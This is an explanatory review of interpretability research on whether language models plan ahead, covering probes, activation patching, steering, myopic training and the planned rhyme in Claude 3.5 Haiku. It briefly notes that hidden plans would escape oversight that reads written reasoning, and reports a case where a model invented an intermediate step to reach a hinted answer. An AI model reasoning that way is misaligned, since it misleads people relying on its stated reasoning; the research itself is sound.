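# Causal tests of planning inside language models: chains of dependent steps versus implicit planning

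## What planning means inside a language model and how interventions test it

Planning ordinarily means working out which actions a goal requires and in what order to take them. How far language models do anything like this is an open research question. A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, and most of its training consists of predicting the next piece of text that people have already written. This training does not explicitly require planning, yet the models write rhymed verse and working programs, in which early words have to suit later ones. An early word may fit because a later word already constrains it, or because the model has learned what usually follows what, with the later word still undetermined. The finished text can look the same in both cases, so researchers study the numbers a model computes while it writes and run experiments that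 alter them.

Planning also matters for safety, because one way to supervise an AI system is to read the reasoning it writes out, and this would miss a plan the model never writes down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give this as a reason for studying such plans. They also argue that only causal evidence can establish that a model has one. Most earlier work looked for traces of the future text inside the model without testing whether they affected what it wrote.

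### From the prompt to the next word

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the word "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

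The layers revise the vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the *residual stream*:

residual stream after layer L = token's initial vector + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

Every layer takes its input from this total and adds its result back in. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an early result may not be used until many layers later. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

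Each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are converted into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. The software appends that token to the input and runs the model again, repeating the process for each new token.

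In this design, a new token cannot alter the activations at earlier positions, because those positions have no access to it. Whatever the model computed at the end of the prompt therefore stays available, unchanged, while it produces the rest of its answer. This means the model could carry a *hidden plan*, which exists only in activations, through its answer, as opposed to a *written plan*, which it states in its output. For the same reason, a researcher can change a single activation, let the model continue, and look for the effect many words later.

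### Two meanings of "implicit"

Researchers use the words "implicit" and "explicit" for two different distinctions, and the overlap causes a good deal of confusion.

The first distinction is between implicit and explicit planning. In *implicit planning*, a model stores or computes something now because it tends to be useful later, without choosing its present output to suit a particular later one. For example, a model that has processed "The keys to the old cabinet" may keep a record that the subject is plural, because a later verb will have to agree with it. Implicit planning includes pre-caching, in which a model uses computation to help predict later tokens even though this makes its prediction of the current one somewhat worse. In *explicit planning*, a model chooses its present output because of a constraint on a later one, as when it produces "an" because the next word will be "accountant".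 "Choosing" here means that a different later word would have led to a different present word, and doesn't imply deliberation.

The second distinction concerns where the plan is. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning implicit if the plan is represented in the model's hidden activations, and explicit if it is part of the model's output, for instance in a written chain of reasoning.

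These two distinctions are independent. In one couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to prepare a line for its last word, "rabbit". Maar and colleagues call this implicit planning because the model writes no outline, but by the first distinction it is explicit because the coming word shapes the words before it. Conversely, a model may begin an answer by listing facts that often prove useful, with no particular later sentence depending on them. This planning is visible in the text but implicit by the first distinction. A causal experiment has to settle the first distinction, so from here on "implicit" and "explicit" refer only to that one, and "hidden" and "written" refer to the second. In these terms, what Maar and colleagues call implicit planning, and Hanna and Ameisen call latent planning, is a hidden plan.

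The alternative to explicit planning is *improvisation*, in which the model chooses each token when it reaches it, without committing to that token earlier. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the two strategies for a rhyming couplet. An improvising model generates the second line token by token and chooses a rhyming word only at the final position. A planning model chooses the rhyming word first and generates the line so that it ends there. An improvising model could still plan implicitly. For example, it could store the sound of the first line's ending because that information is generally useful in verse, but not choose the last word until it reached that position.

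### Forward planning, backward planning and dependency depth

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions that an experiment can check. Suppose the input has *n* tokens and the model has an internal representation of some token or concept *t*.

The first condition is *forward planning*, in which the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n + k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes in between. The second is *backward planning*, in which the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that accommodates *t*. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when both conditions hold.

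Their example shows how a model could plan forward without planning backward. A model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is" and then "Austin". It may well already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the Austin representation also caused the model to produce "is", which is unlikely, since "is" follows from the grammar whatever the capital is. In "an accountant", however, the earlier word does depend on the later one, because "an" is right only before a vowel sound.

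The second condition is therefore mainly what separates explicit from implicit planning. Stored information can meet the first condition just by being useful later. For example, a fact that the model retrieves early and uses late has a causal effect on the later word, but it may not change any of the words in between.

Maar and colleagues define forward and backward planning slightly differently. In their definitions, forward planning creates representations that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning uses those representations to generate the tokens before it. They require the representations to cause the goal token only in *successful* planning, which also requires the intermediate tokens to make the goal more likely. A representation that encodes a later word without affecting it would therefore count as forward planning under their definition but fail Hanna and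 Ameisen's first condition. Below, both terms have Hanna and Ameisen's stricter sense, which is better for a causal test.

A plan may also involve more than one requirement. In a *forward-dependency plan*, a later goal requires earlier steps, possibly a chain of them, and the model chooses its present output accordingly. Despite its name, a forward-dependency plan requires backward planning, so evidence of forward planning alone cannot establish one. The steps lead forward in time to the goal, but an experiment has to show that the model's representation of the goal influences an earlier choice.

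*Dependency depth* is the number of "this requires that first" links between the goal and the present choice. A traveller who wants to fly abroad in June needs a passport, which requires a birth certificate, which requires a letter to the register office. When the traveller writes that letter in March, the choice has a depth of three, because three links separate it from the flight. The choice of "an" before "accountant" has a depth of one.

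Depth is different from time horizon, which is how far ahead a model's representations reach, though the two are easily confused. A model that has begun a letter with "Dear Sir or Madam" can represent "Yours faithfully" several hundred tokens before writing it. The horizon is long, but there is no chain of requirements, because nothing in the body of the letter is there to make the closing possible. Three moves in a board game, each of which makes the next possible, do form a chain, but may take only a dozen tokens to write.

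Choosing the correct first step in a task of depth three does not show that a model represented the steps in between, because it may have learned to pair that type of goal with its usual first step. Similarly, a traveller who makes the same trip every few years may write to the register office out of habit, without thinking about the passport.

### Why reading a future word is not enough

The simplest way to look for a plan is with a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. The model itself does not change. In the linear version that Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use, the probe multiplies the activation **h** by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a vector **b**, and converts the result into a probability for each candidate token:

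probabilities = softmax(*W***h** + **b**)

Training adjusts *W* and **b** until the probe predicts, as well as it can, the word that the model will go on to produce.

In a test of this kind, Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal character. They used a small neural probe to predict which of the four most common animals would appear, based on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer except the first (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). It came close to 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and stayed below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

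A model's future output can be predictable even if the model has not planned it, so better scores do not show that the models had already picked the animal. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations at 4 could very likely predict the 10 that comes three numbers later. But the model can add two each time, without the coming 10 playing any part in producing 6. The activations at 4 predict the 10 because both result from the same rule.

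Less artificial prompts have the same effect. A story about a pond makes a frog more likely to appear and also leaves information about ponds in the activations, from which a probe can guess "frog". Ma and Rui raise a similar worry about verse. If the model attends strongly from the line break to the rhyme word just before it, the activation at the line break will contain information about the rhyme, whether or not any later computation uses it. A probe can also pick up accidental regularities in its training examples.

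For this reason Ma and Rui distinguish two claims. A position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can decode the later word there substantially better than at other positions. It is a "causally active" planning site if replacing its activation substantially redirects the output towards a different rhyme. Even the second, stronger claim is only about the later word, so it corresponds to forward planning and does not establish whether the words before the rhyme have changed to suit it.

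The *logit lens* has the same limit as a probe, though it needs no training. It applies the unembedding step to the activation at an intermediate layer and lists the tokens closest to that activation. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may not show up as a high-ranking token.

### Changing activations

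An intervention changes an activation and records what happens to the output. Three kinds recur in the research on planning.

*Ablation* removes part of a model's computation, usually by setting it to zero. Since a single activation mixes many pieces of information, researchers often break it down into features first. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one concept. Researchers find features with auxiliary networks of two kinds. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from a small number of active features, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, also using a small number of active features. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer, most of which are zero on any given input.

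In the Texas example, a researcher would look for an Austin feature that is active at the word "Texas", set it to zero, and calculate the resulting change in the MLP's output. The researcher would then add that change to the running model and let the model continue. The feature meets the first condition if "Austin" no longer appears, but fails the second if "is" appears just as before.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that zero has no special meaning for an activation. They consider replacing an activation with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) slightly more principled than setting it to zero. They also describe models in which a backup component takes over when researchers disable the usual one. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A weak ablation result may therefore understate the importance of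 the removed component.

*Steering* adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the model's activations during generation. To find the direction, Maar and colleagues run a model on many opening lines that rhyme with "sick" and many that rhyme with "pain". They average each group's activations at the same position, such as the line's last word, and subtract the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at one layer and one token position while the model processes a new line that rhymes with "sick". If the next line ends in a rhyme for "pain", the change at that one position has altered a word several tokens later.

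The strength of an intervention affects whether its results are evidence of planning. Nainani and colleagues suppress features by subtracting their directions, which sometimes makes the model's text degenerate into nonsense. They don't count these cases as planning, because the planned word disappears along with the rest of the coherent text. A more general limitation of steering is that it shows how adding a direction can change a model's behavior, which is weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention.

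*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another, so the model itself produced the inserted vector. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher records both runs, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the other answer in this context. If the answer stays at "Rome", the information that mattered was elsewhere. Researchers usually repeat the test across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

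The choice of prompts determines which information a patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch from "The Louvre is in" tracks the landmark, because that prompt differs from the original only in the landmark, while a patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" tracks the language. Ablation lacks this selectivity because it disturbs all the information the activation carries.

The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can give different results. If a model holds the same information at two positions and needs only one, each is sufficient, but patching out just one changes nothing. If it needs both, each is necessary, but restoring only one does not bring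 the behaviour back.

Hanna and Ameisen applied patching to their animal stories. They replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, with those from the last token of another prompt that had led to a different animal. If the information the probe read there had determined the animal, the patch should have changed the animal to match. It did so in under 10% of cases for every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal still appeared. The patch left all earlier positions unchanged, so the model still had access to the original story, and some commitment to an animal could have been stored there. Even so, the result shows that a good probe score does not establish that there is a plan at the position the probe reads. The sentences also suggest little preparation, since one introduced a "small, curious fox", a description that would suit many animals.

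Testing plans of more than one step also requires distinguishing an intervention's *mediated effect*, which passes through a given intermediate representation, from its *direct effect*, which bypasses that representation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B takes its input from A and only strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching, which lets a patch reach only one chosen component, can distinguish the two.

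The traveller's letter shows why this matters for dependency depth. The flight can lead the traveller to write the letter either through reasoning about the passport and the certificate, or directly, through habit. Cancelling the flight would prevent the letter in both cases. Similarly, changing a model's represented goal would have the same effect whether the model had memorised a first step or worked back through every link. An experimenter could tell the two apart only by interfering with the steps in between.

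## Decoding future text and training without foresight

Training scores a language model only on next-token prediction, but it can still teach the model to store information for much later tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained some models in the usual way and others in a way that removes any reward for preparing ahead. They compared two explanations for why activations at one token are useful at later ones.

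In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at the current token because it will help with later ones, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and the same information happens to help later. A model reading "The keys to the old cabinet" could record that the subject is plural for either reason. This is immediately useful because the word right after "keys" could have been a verb. If the model records the plural for that immediate use, it leaves a breadcrumb that helps with the later verb, but if it does so only for the later verb, it is pre-caching. Only pre-caching is implicit planning, because the model would leave a breadcrumb even if nothing later needed it.

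### How a later error changes an earlier computation

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, in whatever direction reduces its prediction error, or loss. Suppose that each position in the text had its own copy of the weights: θ₁ at the first token, θ₂ at the second, and so on. The loss at position *j*, written ℓⱼ, depends on θⱼ. It also depends on the earlier copies, because position *j* reads activations that they produced. In a real model all the copies are identical, so the total adjustment adds up every one of these dependencies:

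∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with *j* = *i* improve each position's own prediction. The terms with *j* > *i*, which Wu and colleagues call off-diagonal, link the loss at a later position to the computation at an earlier one, so they can teach a model to pre-cache. If storing the plural at token 2 would reduce the error at token 7, the term ∂ℓ₇/∂θ₂ pushes the weights towards storing it, even if this doesn't improve the prediction at token 2.

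*Myopic training* prevents prediction errors at later positions from changing the computation at earlier ones. Later positions still read the earlier activations, but training treats those activations as fixed numbers. An error at token 7 can then change how the model uses the activations from token 2, but not how it computes them. Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a model that doesn't trade accuracy at one position for better predictions at later ones. The proof assumes a much better-behaved loss function than real neural networks have, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee the result in practice.

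The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. The larger the gap, the more good performance depends on pre-caching rather than on breadcrumbs alone.

### A task that requires pre-caching

To check that ordinary training can produce pre-caching at all, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number xₙ and the result of a weighted coin toss, zₙ, which is 1 with probability *p*. It must then output:

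yₙ = xₙ, if zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if zₙ = 1

The sine of a position's number isn't used in that position's answer, so computing it can only help at the next ten positions. The models had two layers, so an efficient strategy was to compute one sine at every position in the first layer and add up the ten stored values in the second. A model that hadn't stored the sines would have to compute all ten at once in its second layer, which is much harder.

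The ordinary models learned the task well, even at *p* = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never needed. Their loss, divided by *p* to make the versions comparable, was between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models' loss was between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always outputs zero gets 1.26, so the worst myopic model had learned nothing useful about the sums.

Each position's sine, sin(10xₙ), could also be decoded from the first layer's output with linear probes. This is better evidence than most probe results because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) are almost exactly uncorrelated. A linear probe could not have calculated the sine from the input, so the model must have done so.

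### Pre-caching in small language models

The effect was much weaker in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, while a model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model got from earlier tokens. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, because all its computation went toward predicting the next token, but soon fell behind.

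A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model might still do a lot of it. To test this, the researchers trained another model that took its earlier activations from the finished ordinary model, so that it only had to predict the next token. If preparing for later tokens had taken up much of the ordinary model's capacity, the new model should have done far better. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

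Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using either ordinary or myopic training. The gap grew steadily with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models. However, all the Pythia models had already had ordinary training, so this gap partly reflects how well each model adapted to the switch to myopic training, and isn't directly comparable with the GPT-2 result.

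These models are old and very small by current standards, and no training passage was longer than 64 tokens. The trend suggests that larger models pre-cache more, but it doesn't show how much.

### Why pre-caching is not explicit planning

Pre-caching is arguably close to explicit planning, because a model that pre-caches uses capacity now for something that helps only later, as someone who plans does. Wu and colleagues describe the larger Pythia models as "planning for the future" in a way that small models can't.

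But pre-caching changes the model's computation without necessarily changing its present output. In the sine task, when the coin shows 0, the right answer is xₙ, whatever happens at the next ten positions. The model computes the sine and stores it, but it outputs exactly what it would have output otherwise, so it isn't choosing that output to serve a later goal.

Training on human text gives another reason to keep the two apart. During this training, the next input token always comes from the text, even if the model would have chosen a different one. The off-diagonal terms can therefore reward a model for computing activations that are useful at later positions, but not for choosing a word that makes the rest of the sentence easier to write. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway,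 so the model doesn't have to continue from its mistake. They suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when trained on their own text, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

Myopic training could even produce explicit planning. A model predicting the word after "Someone who handles financial records is" will do better if it first works out that "accountant" is coming, because "accountant" takes "an". That computation helps with the current token, so the *j* = *i* terms reward it. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, any result of it that later helps predict "accountant" is a breadcrumb. The myopia gap is therefore a poor guide to explicit planning, since a model may regularly choose words for the sake of later ones without a gap, or never do so despite a large one.

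### Decoding what comes next

Most of the other evidence that models prepare for later text comes from decoding that text from their activations. Researchers have decoded single tokens, rhymes, paragraph topics and kinds of plot event. *Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023), an early example, decoded upcoming tokens without calling this planning, according to Hanna and Ameisen. The meaning of such results depends on the baseline, which is how well one could guess the same text without the activations.

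Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover a whole paragraph from the activations at the line break before it. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One of their methods moved the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. The other used a linear map to turn the activations into a summary vector, which a separate network converted into text. They then measured how similar the result was to the paragraph the model had really written, on a scale where 1 means the closest match:

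| What the prediction was based on | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt only | 0.20 |
| Activations moved into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations converted by a linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were thus about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. They revealed the general subject much better than the details. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. Decoding an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt recovered little beyond its subject. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, the next paragraph's topic was barely detectable before the line break and became clear only at the break.

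Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model has not yet written. By this definition, a model that only counts upwards in twos is planning. Their first method also intervenes on the model, and shows that the activations are sufficient to set a topic when the model has no other context. In normal use, however, the model still has access to the prompt. In one prompt, they ask for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about monster trucks, so the activations at the line break may hold a copy of the instruction. They leave open how much the decoded information affects what the model writes.

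### Short and long horizons

The amount of future information also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes, because a probe can learn patterns that the model itself doesn't represent. They instead trained a network to compress groups of activations into a limited set of codes. They then counted how often a code for the prompt, A, occurred together with a code for the activations that determine a later token, B. From these counts they calculated the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

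I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The result is zero if the two codes are unrelated. Its absolute size depends on the compression, so the researchers compare values only within the same experiment.

They trained some small models on sentences from an artificial grammar and others to find a path between two points in a network. In the grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In path-finding it stayed high, and on the shorter paths the prompt's activations were more informative about the second intermediate point than about the first. The models may be working backwards from the goal, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that the last intermediate point may also be easier to determine from the list of connections in the prompt. Models trained to predict several tokens at once showed broadly similar patterns.

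Some of the path-finding problems had two correct routes and one incorrect route, which shared no intermediate points. When a model found one correct route, the researchers measured how much information its prompt activations contained about the other two. On short paths, the ordinary models' activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the incorrect one. On longer paths, where these models solved only 60% of the problems, the ratio was 1.45.

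This suggests that the models did more than store the list of connections, since a stored list would also have given them information about the incorrect route. It doesn't show that they compared the two correct routes before choosing one. Decoding can't establish a plan, because the activations also contain information about the correct route that the model doesn't take.

### The dispute over response planning

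In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use probes and report that activations at the prompt encode properties of the entire response before the model starts writing it. These properties include the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the choice of characters in a story, the final answer to a multiple-choice question, and how confident and factually consistent the answer will be. They take this as evidence that models plan their responses.

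Hanna and Ameisen tested this claim with animal stories, using probes to repeat Dong and colleagues' experiment on story characters. A patch from another prompt guaranteed that the new sentence would begin with that prompt's first token, but the animal changed in fewer than 30% of cases and seldom changed to match the other prompt. This suggests that most of the information the probe detected did not determine the animal.

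The result does not fully refute Dong and colleagues. Llama-3 8B, the only model both teams tested, responded more to the patch than the other models did. Hanna and Ameisen also acknowledge that if several features determine the animal, an experiment would have to change all of them to have a strong effect. They did not test the other properties, such as response length. As with the pond and the frog, a probe may just detect something in the prompt, such as a request for a detailed essay, that makes a long response likely.

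### Predicting and steering events in stories

One way to check for this is to compare a probe with a predictor that sees the same text but not the activations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 2,000 stories by four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship between characters, or the world around them. An event could have more than one label. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events.

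For all four models, the probes did better than guesses based on how common each type of event was, up to at least four events ahead. For the next event in OLMo, one of the four models, the probes scored 0.70 out of 1 and the guesses scored 0.47. Jung and colleagues then trained similar predictors on numerical summaries of the story so far. The probes beat these predictors by 0.04 to 0.09 for the next event, but not reliably for later events. A quarrel in the second scene may make a reconciliation likely in the fifth, and a reader could predict that without access to the model. A better text-based predictor might also close the gap for the next event.

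Jung and colleagues also used their probes to steer OLMo. They added the direction that predicted a change in a relationship to the model's activations, or subtracted it, at the last token of the prompt and every token after that. In 100 stories per condition, adding it at the second-highest strength raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At the highest strength, the rise was 26 points and the fall 33, but some stories became repetitive, and 7 of the 100 written with the direction added contained no events. Steering also changed how common the other two types of event were, so the direction wasn't specific to relationships.

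The same method failed on Gemma, even though future events were easiest to decode from Gemma. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, stronger steering in either direction made relationship events rarer, and much of the text degenerated. Experimenters may therefore be unable to reliably control a property even when it is easy to decode from a model's activations.

Even the success with OLMo is weak evidence of planning, because the steering continued throughout the story. A model that improvised every event would also write more about relationships if steering pushed it towards them at each token. Jung and colleagues accordingly don't claim that the activations at the end of one event determine the next. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the activations only at that point, then check whether a different event followed and whether the sentences leading up to it also changed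 to prepare for it.

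## The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhymed verse allows such a test because the last word of a line must meet a requirement set before the line begins. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, released in October 2024. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

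The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense in the line. A model that improvises would choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line, while one that plans would choose it before starting the line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected to find two parallel paths leading to the last word, one for its sound and one for its meaning.

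### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

To test this, the researchers first had to work out which activations to change. They used a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a replacement model, which approximates the original but consists largely of parts that a person can label. For each prompt, the researchers added error terms to make up the difference between the two models. They also copied the attention patterns from the original model's run. These patterns determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one.

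An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how the features in this replacement model affect one another and the output. To build one, the researchers trace contributions backwards from the output token, remove those that matter little, and group features with similar meanings by hand. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement may reach the same output in a different way.

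In the graph for "rabbit", an important path ran through the line-break token. Features at the word "it" activated features for words with that rhyme. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features then contributed to features at "starving" that promote the output "rabbit".

A story about a carrot could activate a "rabbit" feature through its topic alone, but "habit" has nothing to do with carrots and is a candidate mainly because of its sound. However, the features seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads these words, so their activity alone doesn't establish a plan.

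### Suppressing and injecting words

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the activations of the original model at the line break. They suppressed a word by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, usually ten times as large, and injected a word by setting its features to a positive multiple. In one set of experiments, they kept the text "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and recorded the probabilities of what came next. In another, they let the model write the whole second line again and estimated the probability of each last word from 500 samples per experiment.

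| Change at the line break | Likely endings after "His hunger was like a starving" | Likely last words of a new second line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%; rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
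| Suppress the rhyme with "it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Replace it with a rhyme with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The strongest evidence of forward planning is that suppressing "rabbit" raised the probability of "habit" from 19% to 95%, even though the text before that word was identical. The activations at the line break therefore affected a particular word that came after six others.

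Suppressing the rhyme sound gives weaker evidence of planning, because an improvising model could also have stored that sound at the line break. Storing the sound would explain why suppressing it leads to "jaguar" and "cobra", animals that could be starving but whose names don't rhyme. It wouldn't explain why suppressing "rabbit" changes the word but keeps the rhyme, so the line break must also carry information about which rhyming word to use.

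Injecting "green" tests whether the features are enough to make the model choose an ending it would not otherwise have chosen. The word doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and doesn't make sense after "like a starving". When the model could rewrite the line, it produced "green" much more often, even though the injection was only a third as strong. In one new line, "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", the earlier words suit the new ending.

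In the 500 samples, suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated it as a line ending, but "habit" also became less common, and more lines ended in "it", such as "The rabbit knew he really craved it". This complicates the usual account of the experiment, in which the model switches to "habit" when "rabbit" is suppressed. The intervention reliably removes one ending, but the replacement depends on how much of the line already exists and how the researchers sample the rest.

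### Moving the injection to other positions

The researchers tested whether the features for "green" push the model towards writing "green" wherever they are active. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected those for "green" at each token in turn. The intervention changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

This rules out a general push towards "green", which should work at least as well near the end of the line. Jung and colleagues could not rule that out in their story experiment because they steered at every token. However, the sweep covers only one couplet. Ma and Rui's later sweeps on small open models are better evidence on whether other models use the line break in the same way.

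### The words before the rhyme

The altered endings alone don't show backward planning, because the model might use the stored word only when it reaches the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues therefore made a second attribution graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to "like" through features active before comparisons such as "like a".

The researchers then stopped the line after "His hunger was" and suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The wording changed well before the last word, and in each version it leads naturally to the rhyme. This meets the condition for backward planning and rules out the possibility that the model remembers its chosen rhyme but writes the rest of the line without regard to it.

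When the model rewrites the end of a line, as in this experiment, the new last word may partly result from the new words before it, because "a powerful" makes "habit" likely whatever the model planned. The experiment with the fixed text rules out this influence by keeping the earlier words the same, and it shows that the line break also affects the last word directly. The published results don't show how much of the effect in a rewritten line is direct and how much comes through the new words.

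The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and with "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the lines they present as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal rather than the word. It also isn't clear how strictly they counted matches.

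The 70% measures how often an inserted word takes effect, not how often the model plans a word of its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan.

### Why the couplet has a depth of one

The couplet has a dependency depth of one. To end the line with "rabbit", the model has to choose earlier words that lead there, so it writes "like". "Like", "a" and "starving" each serve that one goal directly, so they don't form a chain.

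The attribution graph runs from the rhyme sound to "rabbit", then to the comparison features, and finally to "like". These are steps in a computation, and a computation of many steps can serve a single requirement, so the length of the path doesn't by itself show a longer chain of dependent steps in the plan. The link from the rhyme sound to "rabbit" reflects a constraint from the existing text. The comparison features could perhaps count as an intermediate goal, but "like" opens the comparison, so it isn't a separate step that has to come first. The reported interventions change the planned words and the rhyme sound, but none changes the comparison features while leaving "rabbit" unchanged.

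Lindsey and colleagues did run such a test on a factual question. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed an intermediate "Texas" step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the probability of "Sacramento" rose to 97%. The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model combined the two-step route with a shortcut. The two-step route is a chain of inferences towards the next word, in which no earlier choice depends on a later goal.

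The same paper describes another case of working backwards, in a maths problem that came with a hint about the answer. The model appeared to start from the suggested answer and invent an intermediate result that would lead to it, which Anthropic describes as a form of motivated reasoning. As in the couplet, a later target influences an earlier part of the text, but the reported link is again between the target and one intermediate result.

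### Limits of the evidence

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one couplet, which the researchers chose because their method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs. The couplet therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does so in ordinary writing.

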